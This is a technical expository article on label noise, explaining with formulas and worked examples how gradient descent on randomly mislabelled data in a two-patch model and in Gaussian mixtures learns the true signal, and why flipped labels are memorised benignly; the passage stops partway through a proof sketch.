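# Whether gradient descent on mislabelled data learns the true signal or its negation

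## The question and the model in which it is posed

Label noise means wrong labels in a classifier's training data. In supervised learning, an algorithm is given inputs, such as photographs, each with a label naming its class, and adjusts a model until its predictions match the labels. People and software assign those labels, and both make mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in the test sets of ten widely used datasets. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, which contains sketches. Training sets contain such errors too, and each wrong label pushes the model towards the wrong answer while the correct labels push the other way.

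One example comes from ImageNet-1k, a collection of over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Its "tiger cat" class is meant for domestic cats with striped coats, but Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found that many of the animals in it are tigers, which have their own class. When they ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text, on the class's training images, it classified 23.8% of them as tigers.

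A neural network trained to distinguish only two classes, tigers and striped cats, may respond to one of these mislabelled tigers in several ways. It may learn the real difference between the animals from the correctly labelled photographs. It may also learn that difference backwards, so that the more an animal looks like a tiger, the more firmly the network classifies it as a cat. Or it may fit the label through accidental details of the photograph, such as a particular branch or patch of shade, which don't help it classify any other picture. A network can combine these, for instance by learning the real difference and memorising the few images that contradict it. How it classifies new images depends on which part dominates.

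### Two patches and a coin toss

Real photographs are too irregular for exact theorems, so theorists work with artificial data in which the useful part of an input and the accidental part are separate. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, took the idea from images, where only some patches have anything to do with the class. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, added wrong labels. Their model generates each example in four steps:

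1. A fair coin sets the true label ŷ to +1 or −1.
2. The observed label y equals ŷ with probability 1 − p and −ŷ with probability p. The flip rate p is below 1/2.
3. One of two patches, picked at random, receives the vector ŷμ. The true signal μ is a fixed direction in d dimensions, the same for every example.
4. The other patch receives a noise vector ξ. Its d coordinates are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and standard deviation σ, unrelated to the class.

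The training algorithm receives the two patches and y, but not ŷ. An example is clean if y = ŷ and flipped if y = −ŷ.

The length of μ, written ‖μ‖, is the signal strength. A noise vector has a typical length of σ√d, because it has d coordinates whose squares average σ². The signal-to-noise ratio is SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d). In one of the simulations by Kou and colleagues, σ = 1, d = 100 and ‖μ‖ = 5, so the noise vectors have a length of about 10 and the SNR is 0.5. Learning can still succeed when the ratio is below 1, because every example contains μ or its negative, while each noise vector occurs only once.

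That single occurrence also makes memorisation possible. In high dimensions, two independent noise vectors are almost perpendicular. With σ = 1 and d = 10,000, the inner product of a noise vector with itself is about 10,000, while with another it is typically about 100 in size. Moving a network's weights along one example's noise vector therefore changes its output a lot on that example and very little on the others. Cao and colleagues point out that when d exceeds the number n of training examples, a classifier can fit every training label through the noise vectors alone. Its predictions on new examples are then random, because those examples have new noise vectors.

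The model has a single signal and draws the noise from the same distribution for both classes, and both simplifications matter for real images. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, object to the second. They argue that in real data the variation within a class differs from class to class, and that a network that memorises this variation can pick up features that help with unusual examples. Tigers and house cats tend to appear against different backgrounds, so the background of a photograph is seldom pure noise.

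### The network and its training

Kou and colleagues train a small convolutional network on this data. Each of its filters, or neurons, is a vector w of d adjustable weights. A filter takes the inner product of w with a patch and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max{0, z}, to the result, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network is convolutional in that it applies each filter to both patches, so it doesn't matter which patch holds the signal.

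The network has m positive filters, which count towards class +1, and m negative filters, which count towards class −1. For an input x with patches x₁ and x₂ the output is

f(x) = (1/m) Σ [ReLU(⟨w, x₁⟩) + ReLU(⟨w, x₂⟩)] over the positive filters − the same average over the negative filters,

and the sign of f(x) is the predicted class. The first layer consists of the filters. The second layer consists of the factors +1/m and −1/m, which stay fixed during training.

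In a network that has learned the true signal, the positive filters lean towards μ and the negative ones towards −μ. A patch containing μ then activates the positive filters and makes the output positive. "Learning μ" therefore describes the network as a whole, since half its filters should lean towards −μ. In a network that has learned the flipped signal, these directions are reversed, and the signal patch produces the wrong answer every time.

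Kou and colleagues measure the network's error on an example with the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))). The loss is close to zero when the output agrees strongly with the observed label, and it grows roughly in proportion to the size of the output when the two disagree. The size of its derivative, 1/(1 + exp(y·f(x))), is the example's loss weight, which sets how strongly the example affects the filters' updates. The loss weight is about 0.95 when y·f(x) = −3, so an example whose observed label the network gets clearly wrong has almost its full effect. The weight falls to 0.5 at zero and to about 0.05 at +3, where the network already fits the observed label.

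Gradient descent fits the model, starting from small random weights. At each step, it computes how the average loss over all n training examples would change with each weight, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The only label used in this calculation is y, so the same rule moves the model's prediction towards the wrong label on a flipped example and the right label on a clean one.

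### How a wrong label points to −μ

If tigers have true label +1, their signal patch is μ, so the misfiled tiger has the signal patch μ and the observed label −1. In an error-free dataset whose signal is −μ, an example of class −1 would have the same label and the same signal patch, since (−1)(−μ) = μ. In general, a flipped example has the signal patch ŷμ = −yμ, which is what a correct example with label y would have if the signal were −μ. The noise patch ξ doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because it is independent of both the true and observed labels.

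Nothing in a single example therefore shows that its label is wrong. In a training set of 1,000 examples with p = 0.1, about 900 support μ and about 100 support −μ, and only these proportions distinguish the true signal from its negation. The two directions would have equal support at p = 1/2, and above that more examples would support −μ.

The question comes from a warning by Kou and colleagues that wrong labels "may trick the learner into capturing the adversarial signal", by which they mean −μ. In their formula for one step of gradient descent, each example's contribution along μ includes the factor yŷ, which is +1 for a clean example and −1 for a flipped one. Each contribution also includes a loss weight, so a minority of flipped examples could in principle outweigh the clean majority if their loss weights were much larger. Kou and colleagues prove that this does not happen under their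 conditions, which include a flip rate below some small constant, a stricter requirement than a rate below 1/2.

The word "adversarial" is unfortunate, since the model has no attacker and labels flip at random. The word also has two established uses. Adversarial examples are inputs altered to mislead a classifier. *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width* (Frei, Cao and Gu, 2021) describes adversarial label noise as the most general kind of label error, in which the chance of a flip may depend on the input in any way. The vector −μ is neither of these, so "flipped signal" is a safer name for it.

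### Three outcomes and one formula

The clean test error e is the share of new examples whose true class the network predicts wrongly. It separates the possible outcomes:

- e near 0: the network has learned the true signal.
- e near 1/2: it has learned neither direction well enough to matter, and its predictions depend on the noise vectors of the new examples.
- e near 1: it has learned the flipped signal and is systematically wrong.

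Training error cannot replace e, because with enough dimensions a network can fit every observed label in all three cases by memorising the examples that the signal it has learned misclassifies. Whether e ends up near 0 or near 1/2 depends on how the signal strength compares with the noise, the dimension and the sample size. A value near 1 requires a further condition, such as wrong labels that outnumber or outweigh the right ones.

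Test labels may be noisy as well, and Kou and colleagues measure error against labels that flip at the same rate p as those in training. A prediction disagrees with the observed label in two situations. Either the network is wrong about the true class and the label is clean, which has probability e(1 − p), or the network is right and the label has flipped, which has probability (1 − e)p. Adding the two gives

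error against noisy labels = e(1 − p) + (1 − e)p = p + (1 − 2p)e.

| What the network has learned | Clean test error e | Error against noisy labels, p = 0.1 | Error against noisy labels, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True signal | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flipped signal | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

At p = 0.1, a perfect classifier has an average error of 0.1 on noisy test labels, and no classifier can do better. As p approaches 1/2, the error rates for the different outcomes converge, so a noisy test set becomes less useful for distinguishing them. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025), which analyses the same network, instead counts errors against the true label. A test error of 0.1 in that paper means that one prediction in ten is wrong, but in the work of Kou and colleagues, at p = 0.1, it means that every prediction is correct.

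The derivation multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if label flips are independent of the network's mistakes. Otherwise, the error against noisy labels is e + p − 2q, where q is the probability that the network is wrong and the label has flipped on the same example. A network that reproduced the annotators' mistakes exactly would have e = p = q and a measured error of zero. Real benchmarks show a milder form of this. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on mislabelled test examples, larger models agreed with the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and with the corrected labels less often.

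### Other kinds of label noise

The simplest kind of label noise, called random or symmetric noise, flips each label independently at the same rate. Actual errors usually have more structure. Under class-dependent noise, the flip rate differs between classes but is constant within each. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (Zhu, Zhang and Ren, 2026) gives the example of annotators who label wolves as huskies at a steady rate, whatever the picture. ImageNet's errors involving tigers are similarly one-sided. OpenCLIP classified nearly a quarter of the "tiger cat" images as tigers, but only 0.1% of the "tiger" images as domestic cats of either kind.

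Write ρ₊ for the flip rate in class +1 and ρ₋ for the rate in class −1. Zhu and colleagues relate the observed label to the true one by

P(y = +1 | x) = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)·P(ŷ = +1 | x) + ρ₋,

and they require ρ₊ + ρ₋ < 1, which keeps the factor in brackets positive. A higher chance of the true class then still means a higher chance of the matching label. This is weaker than requiring each rate to be below 1/2, as *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* does, and the difference has consequences. With ρ₊ = 0.6 and ρ₋ = 0.1, an input certain to belong to class +1 receives the label +1 with probability 0.4, and an input certain to belong to class −1 receives it with probability 0.1. The labels remain informative. Yet a classifier that simply predicts the likelier label would answer −1 every time and, with balanced classes, reach e = 1/2.

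Under input-dependent noise, the flip rate varies from one example to the next. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, degrade images step by step to show how such noise arises. As the contrast of one photograph of a dog drops, the fur and snout disappear, the silhouette remains, and "cat" becomes a plausible label. These errors are concentrated among examples with a weak signal, whereas the two-patch model flips the labels of typical examples. Some theorems cover such errors. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, let an adversary choose which labels to corrupt and limit only the overall share, though their inputs add signal and noise in a single vector and their network uses a smoother activation than ReLU.

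In all of these settings the labels go wrong once, before training starts, and a wrong label pushes the weights in the same direction at every step until the network fits it. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead studies training that starts from correct labels and deliberately flips a small random selection afresh at each step. Each example's gradient along its own noise vector then keeps changing sign, which prevents memorisation from building up. For a low SNR, the paper proves that ordinary gradient descent fits the correct labels but still has a test error of at least 0.24. With fresh flips the training loss stays high, but the test error falls towards zero when d is much larger than n². The network in the paper squares the ReLU output, and the benefit depends on the flips being temporary, so the result gives no reason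 to expect the same benefit when labels are permanently wrong.

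## The sign and the size of the learned signal

The effect of permanently wrong labels is easier to see in a linear classifier than in a neural network. A linear classifier has a single weight vector w and predicts the sign of ⟨w, x₁⟩ + ⟨w, x₂⟩, the sum of the inner products of w with the two patches. One patch holds ŷμ and the other holds ξ, so this sum equals ⟨w, x⟩ with x = ŷμ + ξ. For a linear classifier, the two-patch model is therefore the same as a Gaussian mixture, in which the inputs are scattered around μ for one class and around −μ for the other. The calculations below are illustrations because they replace random quantities with their typical values, and theorems about the Gaussian mixture show how far they can be trusted.

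### One step from zero

Gradient descent starts here at w = 0, where the output is zero for every input and every example has a loss weight of 1/2. The first step moves w in the direction of the average of y·x over the training set. A clean example contributes μ plus noise to this average, and a flipped example contributes −μ plus noise. If a share p of the examples is flipped, the result is

w ∝ (1 − p)μ − pμ + ξ̄ = (1 − 2p)μ + ξ̄,

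where ξ̄ is the average of the vectors yᵢξᵢ. The noise vectors point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, so ξ̄ has a typical length of only σ√(d/n), compared with σ√d for a single noise vector.

A new example has its own noise vector ξ, and the classifier gets it right if ŷ⟨w, x⟩ = ⟨w, μ⟩ + ŷ⟨w, ξ⟩ is positive. The first term is the same for every example. The second is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖. The clean test error is therefore

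e = Φ(−⟨w, μ⟩/(σ‖w‖)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This formula is exact for any linear classifier on this data. The error is below 1/2 when ⟨w, μ⟩ is positive and above 1/2 when it is negative.

After one step, ⟨w, μ⟩ is about (1 − 2p)‖μ‖², because ξ̄ is almost perpendicular to μ. If n‖μ‖² is well below σ²d, the noise part of w is much longer than the signal part, and ‖w‖ is about σ√(d/n). Substituting both values gives

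e ≈ Φ(−(1 − 2p)·√(n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d))).

The square root contains the signal strength, the noise, the dimension and the sample size. It is never negative, so only the factor 1 − 2p can change the sign.

With balanced classes, the one-step classifier's w points along the difference between the average input labelled +1 and the average input labelled −1. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, obtain the same classifier from the loss 1 − y·f(x), which gives every example the same weight however well the model fits it. They prove that, with unlimited data, the classifier that minimises this loss is as accurate when labels are randomly flipped at any rate below 1/2 as when every label is right.

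The logistic loss has no such general guarantee. As van Rooyen and colleagues recall, Long and Servedio showed in 2010 that for a large family of convex losses, including the logistic loss, a linear classifier could separate some datasets perfectly, yet random label flips at any nonzero rate make the classifier trained on them no better than guessing. For the Gaussian mixture, however, Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) prove in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* that when p < 1/2, the weights with the lowest expected logistic loss are a positive multiple of the best possible weights. When the Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, those weights point along μ. With unlimited data, then, the flips would neither reverse nor tilt the classifier, so any reversal or tilt comes from having a finite training set.

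### A numerical example

With n = 100 training examples in d = 40,000 dimensions and σ = 1, a noise vector has a length of about 200, and averaging over the examples reduces this to about 20. At p = 0.1 the approximate error is Φ(−0.04‖μ‖²), and at p = 0.9 it is Φ(+0.04‖μ‖²).

| Signal strength ‖μ‖ | SNR | Clean test error, p = 0.1 | Clean test error, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 44% | 56% |
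| 5 | 0.025 | 16% | 84% |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

The approximation slightly underestimates the error in the last row, where the signal part of w has length 6.4 and is no longer negligible compared with 20. Including it raises the error at p = 0.1 from 0.5% to 0.7%.

The sign of the learned signal depends on whether most of the labels are correct, and a stronger signal makes that sign easier to detect. At p = 0.1, raising ‖μ‖ from 2 to 8 takes the classifier from barely better than chance to almost always right. At p = 0.9, the same increase makes it almost always wrong. When the signal is weak, the sign can be hard to determine from test error. On a test set of 100 examples, chance alone typically moves the measured error by about five percentage points, so a classifier with a true error of 44% or 56% could be mistaken for one that guesses at random.

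Wrong labels also shrink the learned signal well before they reverse it. The flip rate p and the sample size n enter the approximate formula only through (1 − 2p)²n, so 100 examples are equivalent to 64 clean ones at p = 0.1 and to only 4 at p = 0.4. With ‖μ‖ = 8, raising p from 0.1 to 0.4 increases the error from 0.5% to about 26%, although the sign is still right.

Strictly, the sign depends on how many labels in the training set actually flip. At p = 0.1, that number is usually within a few of 10, and a flipped majority is practically impossible. At p = 0.45, more than half of the 100 labels flip about 13% of the time. Counting is enough here because every example has the same signal strength and, at the first step, the same loss weight. If either differs between clean and flipped examples, the sign depends on which group has the larger weighted total.

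### Fitting every label

In this example, the classifier reproduces all the wrong labels after a single step, even though w leans towards μ and the flipped labels correspond to −μ. It also makes almost no errors on new examples. The average that forms w contains each training example's own noise vector, divided by n. When the classifier is applied to that example again, this part contributes ‖ξᵢ‖²/n, or about 400, in favour of the observed label. The signal contributes (1 − 2p)‖μ‖², about 51 when ‖μ‖ = 8, and on a flipped example it counts against the observed label. The other noise vectors add a random amount of around 20. The total on a flipped example is therefore about 350 in favour of the wrong label.

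Further training changes w, and when d exceeds n, infinitely many weight vectors fit every label. Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, describe which one gradient descent approaches. With the square loss, (1 − y⟨w, x⟩)², it converges to the shortest w for which ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ = yᵢ on every training example. With the logistic loss, the weights grow without bound because a larger output always lowers the loss further, but their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, the shortest w for which yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ is at least 1 on every example. Wang and Thrampoulidis prove that the two classifiers coincide in high enough dimension, and that under stronger conditions this also holds with randomly flipped labels.

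The smallest-norm classifier has a simple formula if the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular to one another and to μ, and all have length σ√d. Real noise vectors come close to this in the example, where the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 0.005. The shortest w then has no component outside these directions, so

w = γ·μ/‖μ‖² + Σ ρᵢ·ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖².

The signal coefficient is γ, and the noise coefficient of example i is ρᵢ. Kou and colleagues use the same decomposition for the neurons of their network. Because the directions are perpendicular, ⟨w, μ⟩ = γ and ⟨w, ξᵢ⟩ = ρᵢ. So γ is also the signal margin, the amount the signal adds in favour of the true class on any example, seen or unseen. Its value can be derived in four steps.

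1. Fitting example i requires ŷᵢγ + ρᵢ = yᵢ. Multiplying by yᵢ shows that the noise must supply yᵢρᵢ = 1 − γ on a clean example and yᵢρᵢ = 1 + γ on a flipped one.
2. The squared length of w is therefore γ²/‖μ‖² + (n/(σ²d))·[(1 − p)(1 − γ)² + p(1 + γ)²].
3. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to γ is zero, which gives γ/‖μ‖² = (n/(σ²d))·[(1 − p)(1 − γ) − p(1 + γ)] = (n/(σ²d))·(1 − 2p − γ).
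4. Since n‖μ‖²/(σ²d) = n·SNR², solving for γ gives

γ = (1 − 2p) · n·SNR²/(1 + n·SNR²).

The first factor, between −1 and 1, sets the sign of the learned signal, and the second, between 0 and 1, sets its size. Training to a perfect fit changes how large the signal can get, but its sign still depends only on whether clean examples outnumber flipped ones.

Step 1 also shows how the classifier fits a wrong label. On a flipped example, the signal contributes −γ towards the observed label, so the example's own noise vector must contribute 1 + γ to bring the total to 1. A clean example needs only 1 − γ from its noise. The classifier therefore memorises both kinds of example, but the flipped ones more strongly. Each example's weight in w is proportional to its noise contribution. These weights are all positive, so the smallest-norm and maximum-margin classifiers coincide exactly in the perpendicular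 case.

The table gives the values at p = 0.1 in the running example. Substituting γ and the length of w into the exact formula for e gives the error.

| ‖μ‖ | n·SNR² | Signal coefficient γ | Needed from noise, clean example | Needed from noise, flipped example | Clean test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.992 | 1.008 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 1.047 | 17% |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.110 | 0.890 | 1.110 | 1.0% |
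| 20 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 1.400 | practically 0 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.640 | 0.360 | 1.640 | practically 0 |

The classifier is right on 83% of new examples, although its signal coefficient is only 0.047. The weights have a length of about 0.05, so the noise vector of a new example typically contributes about as much as the signal, 0.05, but with a random sign. Memorised noise contributes about 1 on the training example it came from, roughly twenty times as much. This difference lets the classifier fit wrong labels without ruining its predictions on new examples. Fitting every training label raises the error only slightly compared with a single step, from 16% to 17% at ‖μ‖ = 5 and from 0.7% to 1.0% at ‖μ‖ = 8.

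As the signal grows, the flipped examples gain influence. At ‖μ‖ = 20 they make up a tenth of the data but carry about a fifth of the total weight in w. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) describes the perpendicular-case classifier, after a rescaling, as a weighted average of two others, one fitted only to the clean examples and one fitted only to the flipped examples. The second, which leans towards −μ, has a share that starts at p for a very weak signal and rises towards 1/2 as the signal grows, but never reaches 1/2 when p < 1/2. As Step 3 shows, this is because the combined pull of all the examples along μ is proportional to 1 − 2p − γ, so it fades as γ approaches 1 − 2p and would turn negative only beyond that point.

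### Two thresholds

Two quantities in these formulas mark different changes in behaviour. The first, n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d), determines the test error when the signal is weak. The generalisation threshold is the signal strength at which this quantity is comparable to 1, which is ‖μ‖ ≈ σ(d/n)^(1/4), or about 4.5 in the example. Well below this threshold, the learned signal is too small to stand out from the noise in a new data point, so the test error stays near 1/2 whatever the sign of the learned signal.

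The second quantity is n·SNR² = n‖μ‖²/(σ²d), which compares the signal with an example's own memorised noise. It reaches 1 at the resistance threshold, ‖μ‖ ≈ σ√(d/n), which is 20 in the example. Far below this threshold, γ is close to zero and a flipped example is hardly more difficult to fit than a clean one. Near the threshold, the shared signal starts to make the wrong labels harder to fit. In the one-step classifier, memorised noise contributes about 400 towards the observed label of a flipped example, and the signal contributes 0.8‖μ‖² against it, so the first step no longer reproduces the wrong labels when ‖μ‖ exceeds about 22. Later steps can still fit them, but only with more memorisation.

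Both thresholds are gradual at these sizes. At p = 0.1 the one-step error is about 21% at the generalisation threshold, and γ has reached half its largest possible value at the resistance threshold. Both thresholds concern the size of the learned signal, and crossing them never changes its sign.

When d is much larger than n, there is a wide range of signal strengths between the generalisation threshold and the resistance threshold. In this range the classifier predicts new examples well and also fits the wrong labels easily. In the example, the range runs from an SNR of about 0.022 to 0.1. More data lowers both thresholds, but the resistance threshold falls faster. Halving it takes four times as many examples, compared with sixteen times as many for the generalisation threshold.

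The generalisation threshold limits every possible method, not just gradient descent. Frei and colleagues cite a lower bound by Giraud and Verzelen, which shows that for Gaussian noise with σ = 1 and no wrong labels, no method can guarantee an error below c·exp(−c′·min(‖μ‖², n‖μ‖⁴/d)), where c and c′ are positive constants. When n‖μ‖⁴/d is small, the training set doesn't contain enough information to locate μ. Kou and colleagues find a threshold of the same order for their ReLU network.

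### Theorems on the maximum-margin classifier

Chatterji and Long (2021), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, proved that a maximum-margin linear classifier can fit a training set containing wrong labels and still predict almost as well as possible. Their noise has a standard deviation of order 1 but need not be Gaussian, and an adversary may choose which labels to corrupt, provided that the overall rate stays below a small constant. They also require ‖μ‖² to be at least a constant times log(n/δ), and d to be at least a constant times the larger of n‖μ‖² and n²·log(n/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. The condition on n‖μ‖² keeps the data below the resistance threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error against noisy labels is then at most

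p + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/d)

for some positive constant c. Since p is the error of a perfect classifier on such labels, the second term bounds the cost of everything the classifier has failed to learn. In their proof, Chatterji and Long follow gradient descent and show that the loss weights of any two examples stay within a constant factor of each other, so that a small corrupted minority cannot outweigh the rest and ⟨w, μ⟩ comes out positive.

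The theorem establishes the sign of the learned signal but gives a conservative estimate of its size, because its exponent does not contain n. With n = 100, ‖μ‖ = 8 and d = 40,000, ‖μ‖⁴/d is about 0.1, whereas n‖μ‖⁴/d is about 10. The theorem also does not cover this example, since n²·log(n/δ) exceeds 46,000, which is larger than d, for any δ below 1.

Later work closed most of this gap. Wang and Thrampoulidis obtained a bound with the missing factor of n for Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every direction, and Hashimoto and colleagues extended it to much more general noise and to signals above the resistance threshold. For noise of equal strength in every direction and σ = 1, they bound the excess of the error over p by a constant times

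(1/(1 − 2p)²)·(p·n/d + 1/‖μ‖² + d/(n‖μ‖⁴)).

The last term dominates for weak signals and is the inverse of the quantity in the generalisation threshold. The first term comes from memorising the flipped examples, and increasing the signal strength does not remove it because it does not contain ‖μ‖. The perpendicular calculation gives the same three terms because, up to constant factors, the bracketed sum times its prefactor is the square of σ‖w‖/⟨w, μ⟩, the noise-to-signal ratio in the formula for e.

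Hashimoto and colleagues also prove lower bounds, which show that the threshold is a property of the classifier and not an artifact of the proof. For Gaussian noise, a fixed flip rate and d much larger than n², overfitting is benign when ‖μ‖ is much larger than (d/n)^(1/4), and provably not benign when ‖μ‖ is of that order or smaller. The calculations above leave out the intercept, a constant that practical classifiers usually add to their output. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, finds that including an intercept gives the same sufficient condition on ‖μ‖ when the noise is equally strong in every direction. When it isn't, the proof may require a higher dimension.

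### When the dimension is not large enough

All of these results need many more dimensions than examples, so that the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (Wen, Teng and Zhang, 2022) instead studies the case where d/n stays fixed as n grows. It assumes that ‖μ‖/σ is at least a constant times √(log n), which eventually puts the signal above both thresholds. Without wrong labels, the test error of the maximum-margin classifier falls towards zero as a power of n. With a fixed share of wrong labels, its clean test error stays above a positive constant however large n becomes.

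The perpendicular formula suggests why. For a very strong signal, the ratio ⟨w, μ⟩/(σ‖w‖) stops growing at

(1 − 2p)·√(d/n)/(2√(p(1 − p))).

In the running example, d/n is 400 and the limit is about 27 at p = 0.1, so the remaining error is negligible. With d/n = 4 and p = 0.4, the limit is about 0.4, which corresponds to an error of 34%. The figures for d/n = 4 are rough because the noise vectors are no longer close to perpendicular, but they show that memorising wrong labels can make a classifier inaccurate even when the signal is very strong.

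Stopping training early avoids much of this damage. In the setting of Wen and colleagues, some classifier along the training path has an error that falls as a power of n, but the final classifier's error does not. Buna and colleagues find a similar pattern when the noise is much stronger in some directions than in others. In simulations with n = 972, d = 3,888 and p = 0.1, the test error fell and then rose as gradient descent approached a perfect fit. They also prove that, when d grows like n·log n, any linear classifier that fits all the labels can have an excess error that shrinks no faster than 1/log n. They also show that stopping at the right moment achieves the best rate possible for any method. Their rule stops training once w is four times as long as the best weight vector, but a practitioner would not know that vector's length.

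## How balanced loss weights protect the sign in a ReLU network

For the linear classifier, counting clean and flipped examples was enough to find the sign of the learned signal. The sign is harder to predict in a ReLU network because each neuron responds to only some patches and the loss weights can become unequal during training. Kou and colleagues prove that the learned signal keeps the correct sign by showing that the loss weights stay close enough to each other. Their proof applies when very few labels are wrong, the dimension is very high and the signal stays well below the resistance threshold.

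### What moves a neuron along the signal

The proof follows every filter separately. Let j be +1 for a positive filter and −1 for a negative one. The filter's weights have the same decomposition as those of the linear classifier, with a starting value and the factor j added:

w = w₀ + j·γ·μ/‖μ‖² + Σ ρᵢ·ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖²,

where w₀ is the random starting value. Each filter has its own coefficients γ and ρᵢ, all of which start at zero. Because of the factor j, a positive γ helps the network predict the true class whichever type the filter is.

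One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes γ by

Δγ = (η‖μ‖²/(nm)) · (Σ gᵢ over clean examples − Σ gᵢ over flipped examples),

where gᵢ is the loss weight of example i. Both sums include only the examples whose signal patch activates the filter. The same step changes a noise coefficient by

Δρᵢ = (η‖ξᵢ‖²/(nm)) · j·yᵢ·gᵢ

if ξᵢ activates the filter, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A positive filter therefore moves towards the noise vectors of examples labelled +1 and away from those of examples labelled −1. The true label ŷ does not appear in this second formula, so the network memorises clean and flipped examples by the same rule.

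If no labels are wrong, the second sum in Δγ is empty, so γ can only grow. Cao and colleagues relied on this in their proof for error-free data. When some labels are wrong, the sign of Δγ depends on which sum is larger.

Suppose again that tigers are class +1 and cats class −1. A filter with ⟨w, μ⟩ > 0 responds to the signal patches of tigers but not to those of cats. Correctly labelled tigers raise its coefficient γ, mislabelled tigers lower it, and the cats' signal patches have no effect. With 1,000 training examples and p = 0.1, about 450 tigers are labelled correctly and about 50 are mislabelled. γ grows as long as the average loss weight of the mislabelled tigers is less than nine times that of the correctly labelled ones. In general, the critical ratio is (1 − p)/p, which is 99 at p = 0.01 but only 1.5 at p = 0.4.

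A positive filter may also start on the wrong side, with ⟨w, μ⟩ < 0, where it responds to cats. The correctly labelled cats move the filter away from −μ, which weakens that response. The filter's γ grows too, and if it grows enough, ⟨w, μ⟩ becomes positive.

Unequal flip rates affect this network differently from a linear classifier because each filter responds to only one true class at a time. The one-step linear classifier pools the two classes, so with balanced classes its sign depends on the average of the two rates. In the ReLU network, if more than half of one class's labels are flipped, the early updates go the wrong way for every filter that responds to that class, however accurate the other class's labels are. This fits the requirement in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* that each rate be below 1/2.

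### How the loss weights could become unequal

At the start of training, every loss weight is close to 1/2, so the clean majority pushes γ up. Learning the signal could then unbalance the weights. An example's margin, y·f(x), measures how strongly the output agrees with the observed label. If the network had learned only the signal, and the signal contributed s in favour of the true class, clean examples would have a margin of s and flipped ones a margin of −s. Each flipped example would then have exactly eˢ times the loss weight of a clean one. At p = 0.1, this ratio reaches nine when s is about 2.2, and above that the flipped examples would push γ back down. As γ fell, the ratio would fall too, so s would settle near 2.2. This kind of imbalance limits the size of the learned signal but does not change its sign.

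Unequal noise would be more dangerous. If the clean examples had much longer noise vectors than the flipped ones, the network would memorise the clean examples first. When the clean examples had a margin of 3 and the flipped ones were still near 0, their loss weights would be about 0.05 and 0.5 respectively. Each flipped example would then count more than ten times as much as each clean one while the learned signal was still small, and if this lasted long enough, γ could become negative. In the two-patch model, the noise has the same distribution whether or not a label flips, and its length hardly varies in high dimensions, so such a difference is very unlikely. The proof still has to show that no other imbalance builds up over thousands of steps.

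### Automatic balance

Kou and colleagues show that the margins of any two training examples never differ by more than 5, using an argument they call the automatic balance of coefficient updates. The ratio of two examples' loss weights is at most the exponential of the difference between their margins, so no example's weight is ever more than e⁵ (about 148) times another's.

The first step is to show that an example's margin depends mainly on its own memorised noise, meaning its noise coefficient averaged over the filters of the class in its observed label. The theorem requires d to exceed large constant multiples of both n‖μ‖²/σ² and n², with additional logarithmic factors in both cases. The first condition keeps n·SNR² well below 1, so the signal makes little difference to the margin of any training example. The second keeps the noise vectors nearly perpendicular, so memorising one example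 barely changes the output on the others. For any two examples, the gap between their margins differs from the gap in memorised noise by at most 1.75.

Differences in how far the network has memorised each example's noise shrink during training. An example with a smaller margin has a larger loss weight, so the next step moves the filters further along its noise vector. The loss weight is about 0.27 at a margin of 1 and about 0.05 at a margin of 3. If the noise vectors of two examples with these margins activate equally many filters, the network memorises the one with the smaller margin more than five times as fast.

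The ReLU complicates this, because a filter learns nothing from a noise vector that doesn't activate it. If an example's noise activated very few filters, the network might never fit that example as well as the others. At random initialisation, each noise vector activates about half the filters of the labelled class. Kou and colleagues show that, with enough filters, every training example's noise activates at least 40% of them, and that these filters remain active throughout training. One example can therefore have at most 2.5 times as many active filters as another.

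The proof then tracks the gap in memorised noise between any two examples and shows that it never exceeds 3.25. There are two cases:

- **The gap is at most about 2.9.** The learning rate is small enough that a single step cannot push the gap above 3.25.
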